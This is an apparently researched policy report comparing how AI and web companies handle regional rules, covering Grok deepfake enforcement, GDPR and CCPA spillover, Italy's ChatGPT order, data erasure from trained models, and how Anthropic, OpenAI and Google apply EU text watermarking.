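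In October Ofcom narrowed its investigation further to concentrate on illegal content, setting aside the duties on protecting children without making findings on them. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator had found that unverified accounts could view some age-restricted pornography, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it at once. Ofcom aims to publish another update before the end of the year. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

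The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of bringing Grok into its service in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A Commission official said that X's new measures had not convinced the Commission, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*. On 3 December, Vergnolle still described the outcome as pending. Vergnolle also notes that none of the three annual risk reports X has published under the Digital Services Act assesses Grok.

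From 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act also bans AI-generated intimate content made without consent and child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. A developer could implement both safeguards in the service layer, and only for Europe.

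X's editing block went further than this ban in one respect, at least on paper. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that the ban covers intimate body parts and sexually explicit acts. X had promised in January to stop edits that put people in bikinis, for users everywhere. This counts against the view that companies never exceed the legal minimum. Enforcement may be uneven, since 81 members of the European Parliament have warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lack a proper framework for the ban.

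California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The letter relied partly on a two-week-old law against deepfake pornography, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026). Bonta also acknowledged the steps xAI had taken in the days before.

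On 23 November two other states, Virginia and Oregon, sued several Musk companies under their consumer protection laws. Virginia argues that X's January statements about its safeguards were misleading, because people could still make the images in the standalone app and on the website, and it wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. The company replies that it acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). If Virginia wins, companies will have a reason to make sure that a safeguard works before they announce it, and perhaps also to announce less.

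### Late launches, licences and withdrawals

Companies can also comply locally by holding a product back. In 2024 Apple withheld its Apple Intelligence features from iPhones in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and released them there in spring 2025. OpenAI's age prediction for ChatGPT also reached other markets before the EU. Such delays do not change the model, and when the delayed feature is a safeguard, users in the stricter market go without it for longer.

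A technical block seems unworkable for open-weight models, so Meta used a licence to restrict them in the EU instead. The licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, gave people domiciled in the EU and companies based there no rights to the models that could read images. The exclusion did not cover users of finished products, so someone in Paris could use an American app built on a model that a Paris start-up had no right to build on. A licence can't prevent downloads, but it can deter law-abiding businesses. It also weakens the argument that a developer who releases a model openly must choose one standard for the whole world.

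An Illinois law of August 2025 barred companies from offering AI therapy but let licensed therapists use AI for tasks such as administration. In response, the therapy chatbot Ash blocked users in Illinois and urged them to complain to their legislators. General-purpose chatbots, which many people also use to talk about their troubles, stayed available there, with no visible change to the underlying models.

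### Where local compliance runs into trouble

The Grok case offers little evidence on how often users get around location checks with a VPN. The testers got their images through ordinary accounts and entry points the company had overlooked, so they didn't need to disguise their location. The case does support a broader worry that companies can overlook some routes to a model, and a block doesn't stop people who use those routes.

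Travel also complicates location-based compliance. A rule may protect a resident of one state who is using a chatbot in another, so the company has to decide whether home or present location counts. Images pose a worse problem because the person the law protects is often not the user. A man in a country without a deepfake law can generate a picture of a woman in Leeds and post it where her colleagues will see it. A geoblock doesn't prevent this because it checks his location, not hers. Duties such as California's on self-harm protect the user, so applying safeguards only where the law requires them works much better.

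Pressure from several regulators at once can also make a single worldwide change simpler than a list of local ones. The Grok case supports this. At least nine authorities had acted or threatened to act by mid-January, and X moved from a restriction on free users to an editing block for everyone. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre attributes this change to pressure from European regulators. But the same pressure produced only a geoblock for generated images. Many regulators acting together may be enough to spread a restriction when the company expects to lose little by it, but not when it expects to lose customers.

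Finally, every version needs testing, so complying locally costs much more than writing a switch. Ten local rules, two age groups and three ways of reaching the model, for instance, make 60 combinations, and a new release of the model can break any of them. On Grok, the same request could succeed or fail depending on which button a user pressed. A worldwide rule needs testing too, since X's editing block was supposed to be the same for everyone and had similar gaps. A single check beside the image generator, which every request had to pass, would have closed most of the routes the journalists used, whether X applied it in one country or in all of them.

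## What privacy law did outside its own territory

Strict regional privacy rules have applied to websites since 2018, so researchers have had much longer to study how companies respond to them than to any AI law. Researchers can also easily observe a website from several countries at once and see whether it complies only where the rules apply.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires organisations to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using personal data, to collect no more than they need, and to let people see, correct, delete or move their data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

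The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in effect since 2020, gives Californians the right to see, correct and delete the data that larger businesses hold on them, and to stop those businesses from selling or sharing it. People have to make these requests themselves, but a covered website must typically have an opt-out link on its home page, according to Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues' *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024).

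Some people outside the EU have GDPR rights by law, which complicates any test of the Brussels effect. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) explains that the regulation binds a website located in the EU even when the visitor is in Brazil, and also binds a Brazilian website that targets people in the EU. It does not apply when both the site and the visitor are elsewhere. A change in that last case is the best evidence that companies follow the regulation where they don't have to.

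### What websites promised

In *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter tested whether the cost of treating customers differently pushes companies to apply the strictest rule everywhere. Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites between November 2017 and October 2019. Of these websites, 357 were popular American sites run from outside the EU, and the rest were for German or British users.

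In the two weeks around the GDPR's start, new text made up almost 20% of the average American privacy policy. The added text did not necessarily give Americans more rights, so Frankenreiter also used a hand-coded sample of 150 American sites, scored on nine GDPR requirements. In October 2018, 52 of these sites met most of the requirements for European users, but only 10 did for American users. The average score was 2.98 out of nine for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans.

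In Frankenreiter's hand-coded sample, 58 of the 150 sites (39%) favoured Europeans. The summary's claim that most American services treat European and American users differently is therefore a little too strong. It holds only among sites that had strengthened their protections. The other 92 sites treated everyone alike, but they are poor evidence for a Brussels effect because at least 82 of them met fewer than half of the requirements for any users.

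Companies responded differently. Google and Facebook each rewrote a single policy for users everywhere. Amazon changed its European policies three days before the deadline and left its American policy unchanged. WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, did much the same. Pinterest showed everyone the same new text but limited rights such as deletion to users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

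Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, found more spillover. They compared the policies that companies showed to American and EU users, and 75% of the companies used the same policy for both. The sample covered 177 companies, according to *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with the two scholars. The 75% figure may overstate the spillover, because identical wording can still give Americans fewer rights, as in Pinterest's policy. But they also found American-facing policies that had adopted GDPR-style protections, such as letting users request copies of their data.

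The two studies also disagree about why companies extend rights. Frankenreiter found that, among 70 American sites that had strengthened their protections, those with more visitors were more likely to give Americans and Europeans the same rights. If the fixed cost of keeping two systems were the main reason, large companies should separate their users more often, because they can spread that cost over more customers. Frankenreiter suspects that publicity and brand matter more. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis consider their results consistent with the cost explanation, and in the interview they say that companies more often extended the protections that were cheaper to provide.

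Their strongest predictor, however, was whether a company had a physical presence in the EU. They suggest that European colleagues, perhaps in-house lawyers, persuade the American part of the company to take the GDPR seriously. For some of these companies the explanation may be legal, since having an establishment in the EU can extend the regulation to customers elsewhere.

### What websites did with trackers

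Many websites load code from other companies to measure traffic, show advertisements or follow visitors from site to site. Peukert and colleagues tracked such third-party connections on more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. The table gives their estimates of the immediate change when the GDPR took effect.

| Website and audience | Third-party domains contacted | Third-party domains that set cookies |
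|---|---|---|
| EU website, EU audience | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU website, audience elsewhere | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Website elsewhere, EU audience | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Website and audience elsewhere | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The GDPR does not legally apply to the last group, so its 2.2% fall looks like a real Brussels effect, but a small and brief one. By November 2018 these sites were contacting far more third parties than before the GDPR. Their use of third-party cookies had also returned to its earlier level by October, when it fell again in all four groups. Peukert and colleagues suggest that this second fall may have been a reaction to new versions of Safari and Firefox, which had begun to block such cookies. If so, the two browser makers reduced cookie use on sites outside the EU after the GDPR's effect there had ended.

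Some of these sites may also have been unsure whether the regulation applied to them. Peukert and colleagues stress how unclear its territorial limits were in 2018, and a small Canadian site with a few French readers might well have removed a tracker just in case. This spillover would come from legal uncertainty and would fade as companies learned where the regulation applied.

More recent measurements show that popular websites track visitors from France much less than visitors from Ohio. For *RegTrack*, Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026) loaded 743 popular websites from eight places at the same time. Before any click on a consent banner, Chrome contacted an average of 9.3 advertising and tracking domains from France and 48.5 from Ohio. After the researchers' software accepted everything, the averages were 33.9 and 56.2. A French visitor who clicks "accept" therefore loses much of the protection,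 but still encounters about 40% fewer of these domains than a visitor in Ohio who also accepts.

The visitor's location mattered much more than the location of the website's servers. Prasad and colleagues dropped sites that failed to load from at least one of the eight places, sometimes because of geoblocking, so their sample leaves out some of the most extreme differences in treatment.

Consent banners also vary with the visitor's location. *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices* (2021) found that the odds of seeing a banner on a .com site were about twice as high from inside the EU. In *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021), visits from outside Europe encountered banners on around 10% fewer sites, and more sites tracked visitors before getting consent. Adding a banner to a website is comparable to changing the service layer of an AI system.

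### Why code and promises can move in opposite directions

Frankenreiter found many American sites withholding GDPR rights from Americans, while Peukert and colleagues found sites cutting trackers for people the law did not cover. The same site can do both. A tracker is a piece of code in a shared page, so deleting it once removes it for every visitor, whereas keeping it only for non-Europeans requires maintaining a location check. Each deletion request takes staff time, and a site can limit the right to deletion to Europeans with one sentence in its policy.

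Written promises also carry legal risk. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its own privacy policy, even if no law required the promise. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a shop in Texas to remove a tracker for everybody without making any written promise to Americans.

Less popular websites accounted for most of the fall in trackers, while more popular ones were more likely to extend rights to Americans. A large company gains more publicity from announcing equal rights and may depend more on income from tracking.

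A company's practice can also fall short of what it announced. In April 2018 Facebook said it would use facial recognition only if people turned it on. Users in the EU did have to opt in, but for many Americans the feature was on automatically, according to a US government complaint that Frankenreiter describes. This was part of the alleged misconduct behind Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019. A researcher who read only the announcement would have recorded opt-in as Facebook's worldwide default.

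### California's opt-out link

California's rule seems to have spread further within the United States than the GDPR's rights did. Tran and colleagues checked 1,016 websites twice a month from January to July 2023, from California and four other states. By the end, 581 sites had shown the opt-out link in at least one state. Of these, 453 (78%) had shown it in all five, including Illinois, which had no comparable privacy law. Only nine had shown it in California alone.

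The link costs little to add, and as more states pass privacy laws, a company that shows it everywhere may avoid changing its site again later. Visitors from different American states are also probably harder to tell apart than visitors from different countries, because the states share a language, a currency and usually a web address. But people who see the link may not be able to opt out. On Walmart's website, a visitor who clicked the link and gave Illinois as their home state could not opt out. Lumen's website let Californians opt out of the sale and sharing of their data, but let Virginians opt out only of its sale and targeted advertising. Tran and colleagues did not test how often such requests succeeded, so the 78% measures how widely websites showed the link.

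Compliance inside California was far from complete. Of 496 American sites that the law very likely covered, 147 had no link, and only 43 of those stated that they did not sell personal data. The law probably did not cover most of the 360 commercial sites with revenue under $25 million, yet 190 of the 360 had a link. Those smaller sites may have copied it from larger ones or been unsure what the law required of them.

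### Companies that promised rights to everyone

The usual example of a worldwide promise is Microsoft's. Four days before the GDPR took effect, Microsoft (2018) announced that it would extend the rights "at the heart of GDPR" to all its consumer customers worldwide. These included the rights to know what data the company collects, correct it, delete it and take it elsewhere. In November 2019 it made a similar promise about Californian law, in a post titled *Microsoft will honor California's new privacy rights throughout the United States*.

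Microsoft's 2018 promise was substantial, but it covered less than the full GDPR. It was for consumers, and it listed rights that a person can exercise through an online dashboard. A company cannot give a customer in Ohio the right to complain to a European regulator. Microsoft also had its own reasons to extend these rights. It had already assigned more than 1,600 engineers to GDPR work, had called for American privacy legislation since 2005, and used the same announcement to recommend its cloud to businesses that had to comply.

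Facebook offered the same settings and controls worldwide but did not commit to European-style rights everywhere, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft pledges to extend EU data rights worldwide* (2018). Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook also moved users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its European subsidiary to an American one. Frankenreiter notes that some observers saw this as a way to avoid European enforcement for those users.

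A company can also take back a voluntary promise. In its April 2018 policy, Airbnb told all users that they could ask it to erase their personal information. By January 2019, the policy offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

### The Italian order against ChatGPT

The first big test of the GDPR on a general-purpose chatbot began on 20 March 2023, when a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation that went beyond the leak. The Garante (2024) later wrote that it had suspected that OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected, had no legal basis for training on that data, and produced inaccurate information about people. It also objected that ChatGPT had no age check.

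By the end of March, the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, had imposed a temporary ban, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. In April the regulator issued a notice, *limitazione provvisoria sospesa se OpenAI adotterà le misure richieste*, which gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet its conditions for suspending the ban. The conditions covered information for users and non-users, their rights over their data, and the legal basis for training on users' data. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

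Some of OpenAI's changes applied to all users. That month it added a switch that turned off chat history and kept new conversations out of training. Users who refused training therefore had to give up their chat history. OpenAI separated the two settings for everyone in April 2024, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade*, which credits regulators' pressure for the first controls. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) reported that OpenAI also published a page on how it trained its models and let people read its privacy information before they signed up. The Garante said that some of the added information also went to people outside Europe, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

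The right to object to training was narrower. Cyprus Mail (2023) reported that OpenAI would provide a new objection form for users in the EU. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* describes one opt-out as open to "everyone" and another as a form for European users. Lewis Silkin's account supports the narrower reading, since OpenAI's page listed the right to object as available in certain jurisdictions.

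Other changes applied only in Italy. People there saw a "Welcome back, Italy" screen and had to confirm that they were 18 or over, or at least 13 with a parent's consent, according to The Fix, an online magazine about the media. This was a weak check because anyone could click the button.

All these changes were to the service layer or to the handling of data for later models, so the order is not evidence that OpenAI altered the model people were already using. The clearest worldwide effect was the training switch, which helped determine which conversations could be used to train future models.

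The Garante did not issue a formal penalty until November 2024, when it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The alleged breaches included failing to report the leak and lacking a legal basis for training, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports, and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

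The court decided only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. In its full reasons, published in May, it found that Italy had no authority to judge the company, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. It did not find that OpenAI's training was lawful. The annulment also does little to explain why ChatGPT changed, because OpenAI made its changes a year and a half before the fine, while it was shut out of the Italian market. Regaining access was probably a more pressing concern than a possible penalty.

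### Whose posts a model learns from

Social networks face the same problem on a larger scale, because they hold years of users' posts. In June 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts after a request from Ireland's data protection authority, Meta's main privacy regulator in the EU. It kept using public posts from the United States. In May 2025 Meta began training on the public posts of adults in the EU and gave them a form to object. American users had no equivalent right to object.

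During the pause, the region that data came from determined whether it was used for training. Afterwards, the main difference between regions was the opt-out. In August 2024, in a case before the Irish High Court, X also agreed to stop using certain posts by Europeans to train Grok.

If a woman in Lyon uses her regional right to object to training, the next model will not learn from her posts, wherever its users are, as with a copyright opt-out. A man in Ohio does not have that right, so his posts help train the model she uses even if he would like to object.

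Leaving one person's posts out of the training data probably changes a model's behaviour very little. Leaving out a whole continent's posts could have a noticeable effect, and Meta argued that its models needed Europeans' posts to reflect European languages and culture. Without them, a model would represent Europeans less well, and it would not necessarily protect anyone else's privacy better.

### Why a trained model is hard to correct

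The GDPR's right to erasure suits a database, where a company can find a person's record and delete it. Training leaves no such record. The developer feeds the model batches of text and adjusts all its weights slightly after each one. In simplified form, a training step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, g(\theta_t, B_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights before the step, $B_t$ for the batch of text, $g$ for the direction that would increase the model's errors on that batch, and $\eta$ for the size of the adjustment. A person's post affects $g$ in the batch that contains it. Every later step then starts from weights that the post has already altered, so the developer can't remove its influence by subtracting that one adjustment at the end.

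The exact remedy is to retrain the model without the post. Suppose a training run has a million steps and the post appears at step 400,000. Even if the developer saved the weights just before that point, it has to repeat the remaining 600,000 steps, or 60% of the run, to honour one deletion request. With thousands of requests, some of the data will almost certainly appear near the start, so the developer will have to repeat nearly the whole run.

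Even that may not be enough, because other people may have written about the same person, and a model can generate a false claim that appears in no document, which leaves nothing in the training data to delete. OpenAI told the Garante in 2023 that, for technical reasons, it could not yet correct inaccuracies, though it introduced a way for people to request the erasure of information they considered inaccurate.

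Developers therefore tend to use substitutes, such as an output filter that blocks answers about a person but leaves the information in the weights. A filter that looks for the name Maria Rossi will also block answers about every other Maria Rossi. A chatbot that searches the web may also find the claim there, even if its weights never contained it.

Another substitute is to exclude the data from later training, which is closer to real erasure, but the person has to wait for the next model. A developer can also train the finished model to avoid the information, though the biology experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is easier to undo than leaving it out of the training data.

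### How far the comparison with websites goes

The privacy studies are good evidence about the service layer. Companies have varied banners, settings and legal rights by location for years, and many found this worthwhile even when they ran one website for everyone. Chatbot companies can do the same with age checks, prompts and opt-out forms, and OpenAI did so in Italy within weeks. This is reason for some suspicion of the claim that AI companies will extend such measures worldwide because separate versions are too expensive.

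The comparison is weaker for rules that affect a model's weights. The nearest equivalent is deleting a tracker from a web page shared by all visitors, but a website can restore the tracker for some visitors the next day. A developer that has left material out of a base model's training data has to train the model further, or start again, to add it. The short-lived drop in trackers outside the EU is therefore a poor guide to how long a change in training data would last.

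Incentives also differ, because tracking brings many websites advertising income, so giving Americans European protections can cost them money on every visit. A safeguard that stops a chatbot from encouraging self-harm costs little revenue by comparison, and withholding it would look much worse. The leading AI developers are also few and well known, which makes them more like the large sites that gave everyone the same rights than the typical site in Frankenreiter's sample. Both differences make worldwide defaults more likely for AI safety measures than the privacy record alone would suggest, though Amazon and WhatsApp show that large companies don't always extend protections worldwide.

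The methods of these privacy studies apply to chatbots more easily than the results do. Prasad and colleagues could detect local compliance because they loaded the same sites from eight places at once, and Walmart's link shows why a tester should also try to use the right a site offers. A comparable chatbot test would send the same requests from several countries, through both the consumer app and the interface that businesses pay to use. If answers differed by country in the app but not through the business interface, the difference would probably lie in the service layer.

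## One watermarking duty, two responses: Claude worldwide, ChatGPT text in the EU only

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to comply with the same European rule on marking AI-generated text. Anthropic chose to mark Claude's text for users everywhere, while OpenAI announced that it would mark ChatGPT's text only in the EU. Both companies named the law as their reason, so there is less doubt than usual that it caused the change.

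### The duty and its dates

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose AI systems generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that it came from AI. It doesn't require a label that people can see. The companies' technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", as quoted by Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal blog. The Act as a whole is broad, but this duty is narrow because it concerns one property of the output and not what a model may write.

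Companies can choose how to mark AI-generated content. The Act's recitals mention watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logging and fingerprints, according to *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026). A code of practice, published in its final form on 10 June 2026, contains more detailed commitments. Independent academics drew it up with more than 100 organisations and experts. Signing is voluntary, but if the Commission approves the code, companies that follow it will be presumed compliant. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Grok's developer was not on the list in late September, but Article 50 also applies to companies that don't sign. A breach can cost €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

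The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, gave systems already on the EU market until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Very short texts are exempt, with a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

California's AI Transparency Act, as SB 1000 amended it in September 2026, covers images, video and audio but not text. It applies to AI providers that are accessible in the state and have at least 1 million users, according to Indicator, an online publication that tested 13 companies' detection tools and found that they needed work. A company that makes images for Californians and Europeans therefore has two legal reasons to mark them, but for text it has only the European one. (China has labelling rules as well, but neither Claude nor ChatGPT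 is available there.)

### How a text watermark works

A language model usually has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence, and a watermark hides a pattern in those choices. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes the method that is easiest to follow. Before the model picks a word, software combines a secret key with the previous word and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the scores of the green words, and the model picks the next word as usual.

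If green and red words would otherwise be equally likely, adding 0.62 to every green score (at a temperature of 1) raises the chance of a green word from 50% to 65%. When "grey" is green and "overcast" is red, the model becomes a little more likely to write "grey" this time. The lists change with the preceding word, so the model doesn't develop a general preference for "grey".

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists without access to the model and count the green words in a passage. The detector then calculates how surprising that count would be in unmarked text:

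$$z = \frac{g - pT}{\sqrt{T\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

Here *g* is the number of green words, *T* is the total number of words, and *p* is the share of green words to expect without a watermark. The expected count is therefore *pT*. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from *pT* by luck, so *z* is the number of standard deviations between the actual count and the expected one. (These are the usual letters for this test, and they have different meanings here from those in the earlier formula for sampling.)

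In a passage of 200 words with half the vocabulary green, unmarked text should contain about 100 green words. If the detector finds 130, then

$$z = \frac{130 - 0.5 \times 200}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} = \frac{30}{7.07} \approx 4.2$$

Unmarked text would score that high less than once in 50,000 passages.

A shorter passage gives a weaker result even if the watermark is equally strong. In a 40-word passage with the same 65% share, 26 words are green and *z* is only 1.9, a score that unmarked text reaches about 3% of the time. The score grows with the square root of the length, so a text has to be four times as long to double the score.

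Editing also weakens the signal. Suppose someone replaces 50 of the 200 words, spread through the passage. Each new word has a 50% chance of being green. The word after it loses its signal too, because the detector now builds that word's lists from a different previous word. About 100 words still carry the watermark, and 65 of them are green. The other 100 include about 50 green words by chance. The green count falls to 115 and *z* to 2.1. A detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages requires a *z* of about 2.3, so it would miss this one. A full paraphrase by another model brings the expected *z* close to zero.

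The signal is also weak where the model has little choice of words. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one sensible continuation, so a watermark can't change it without causing an error. Factual passages, mathematics and code therefore carry less of the pattern than an essay of the same length.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't say they use green lists. Google's method, SynthID-Text, draws several candidate words from the model's ordinary probabilities. The key gives each candidate a secret score, and the candidates compete in a knockout tournament, by default over 30 rounds. The winner becomes the next word, and a detector later checks whether the words in a passage have unusually high secret scores. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the company's method as a version of SynthID-Text that changes only the source of the randomness. OpenAI describes its method, textGrain,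 as a statistical signal in the model's word choices and has promised to release the technology as open source.

### What each company did

The table combines the companies' statements, Hamamoto's account, and *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in its own products | Marked worldwide | EU only, announced October 2026 | Marked in Gemini since 2024 |
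| Text through the developer interface | Marked worldwide | Off unless the customer turns it on | Marked, with no published start date |
| Who can check a text | Eligible organisations and some businesses | Approved researchers and expert organisations | No public tool |

Anthropic says its watermark covers every country for now because the company lacks a "durable way to scope it by region", and that it is still looking at alternatives. It does not argue that people outside Europe ought to have the watermark. If Anthropic finds a reliable way to limit the watermark to Europe, it may well stop marking text elsewhere.

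According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark also covers the developer interface and Claude models that customers reach through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The company has not published detection rates. It says only that confidence grows with the length of a passage and that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely.

On 5 October, OpenAI announced plans to add the watermark over the following weeks for eligible users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding assistant, on all plans in the EU. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations and argues that starting in one region gives the company "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". Developers in any country can turn on the watermark for selected models, so the European rule has produced a worldwide option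 even at OpenAI.

OpenAI published more about performance than Anthropic did. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. In the simple model above, doubling the length should have raised detection from 80% to about 98%. The improvement may have been smaller because some passages offer much less choice of words than others. Detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". According to Hamamoto, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection from about 92% to 66%, and changing 25% reduced it to 17%.

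A false-alarm rate of 1% is also high for many uses. A university that checked 1,000 essays by students who had never used ChatGPT would wrongly flag about ten. It could require a higher score before flagging an essay, but the detector would then miss more of the watermarked essays. OpenAI cites both kinds of error as its reason for keeping the detector off the public web.

Google began first and was marking Gemini's text in 2024, about two years before Article 50(2) applied, so the 2026 deadline can't explain that decision. Few users seem to have noticed. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) remarks that many people were upset about Anthropic's watermark even though Google already appeared to be doing something similar.

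In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, the maker of a small European game asked whether text from the API was marked. A Google representative first said it was not, then checked with colleagues and said in August 2026 that it was. Google does not publish when it began watermarking each model's text, so outsiders cannot tell whether the law prompted it to mark developers' text.

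The game maker had a legal reason to ask. According to developers in the thread, the Commission's guidelines let a business that builds on someone else's model rely on that model's watermark, provided that a way to detect it is available. This gives European businesses a reason to choose a model that marks text by default, which puts commercial pressure on model developers. An OpenAI customer can meet the same need by turning on the optional watermark, and this doesn't affect customers in Brazil.

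### What was running after 2 December

By 3 December, Anthropic's list showed text watermarks in its own products for 19 models, including Claude Opus 3, from 2024, and every newer model on the list. A version of the page from before 10 November showed several older models still without text watermarks. Anthropic therefore completed much of this work close to the legal deadline, which is further evidence that the law determined the timing.

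Text from six older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the temperature or one of two related sampling settings. For example, a developer in Madrid who lowers the temperature of Claude Haiku 4.5 may get unmarked text.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced that its European rollout is complete. In October it scheduled the rollout for the "coming weeks", which would have ended before the deadline, but Hamamoto could not confirm on 6 November that the watermark had reached individual users. Google marked its text but still had no public or self-service tool for checking text from its hosted models.

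The public therefore got little direct use from any of these watermarks. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reported on 2 December that the companies were struggling to let people check whether a text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist formerly at OpenAI who proposed an early version of this type of watermark in 2022, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detectors. Newspapers may qualify for access to Anthropic's detector, but it is not available to someone who wants to check a letter from their landlord.

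### A change that leaves the weights alone

The evidence suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI add their watermarks at the sampling stage, which requires no new training. Anthropic could add a watermark to Opus 3 more than two years after releasing it, and customers can disrupt the mark on some models by changing a sampling setting. OpenAI can turn its watermark on for one customer and leave it off for another. Anthropic says it applies its watermark "at the model level", but in context this means that the mark appears in every product that uses the model.

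The change is shallow, but it reaches further than a system prompt in a consumer app would. Sampling happens on servers run by the developer or its cloud partners, so the watermark also appears in text from other companies' apps. A travel agency in Chile that builds a chatbot on Claude sends its customers marked text, whether or not it has heard of Article 50. (With an open-weight model, whoever runs the model controls the sampling and can leave the watermark out.)

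A model trained on enough watermarked text can also pick up a detectable trace of the pattern, so some of the European watermark may eventually end up in the weights of other companies' models. This would make it possible to detect that a competitor had trained on Claude's answers, but it would hardly change the output of the competitor's model.

### Why the two companies differed

A loss of quality probably doesn't explain the split. OpenAI compared textGrain with several other methods, including SynthID-Text, and found that it performed as well or better. If textGrain had made ChatGPT's writing noticeably worse, OpenAI could have tried a method that Google had already used on a large scale. Watermarking also takes little extra computing. Hamamoto reports that SynthID-Text made Gemini's responses 0.57% slower.

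Customers' objections are a more plausible reason. OpenAI had earlier developed a text watermark but did not release it. In a company survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the chatbot less if it marked their text, according to Search Engine Journal. Internal documents described the watermark as "99.9% effective", so poor detection was apparently not the main obstacle, although OpenAI said people could defeat it by having another model reword the text. Even if far fewer users had cut back, a worldwide watermark could have cost OpenAI more than it saved by running one version.

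OpenAI also worried in 2024 that watermarks could stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to write in English as a second language. This is a reason, unrelated to revenue, not to mark text where no law requires it. But it applies equally to Claude, and Anthropic marked text everywhere.

By October 2026 OpenAI had less reason to fear losing customers, since users who disliked watermarks would have found them in Claude and Gemini too. It still watermarked ChatGPT's text only in the EU. Perhaps OpenAI thought users would object whatever its rivals did, or it saw an advantage in offering unmarked text. The reaction to Anthropic's announcement in August may also have made it more cautious.

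Anthropic says it watermarks worldwide because it had difficulty separating users by region. Both Anthropic and OpenAI can presumably tell roughly where someone using their app is, so the difficulty is with text from the developer interface. There, Anthropic can identify the business that sends a request, but often not the person who will read the answer. A company in Texas might use Claude to write to customers in Lisbon, and the Act can apply to a system outside the EU if people use its output inside the EU.

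OpenAI avoided this problem by leaving the choice to its business customers, who are more likely to know where their readers are. Anthropic could have done the same, so it was not technically forced to mark text worldwide. But it announced its plan two months earlier, when any new Claude model had to support marking from the first day. A worldwide watermark was the quickest option that did not risk missing a European user.

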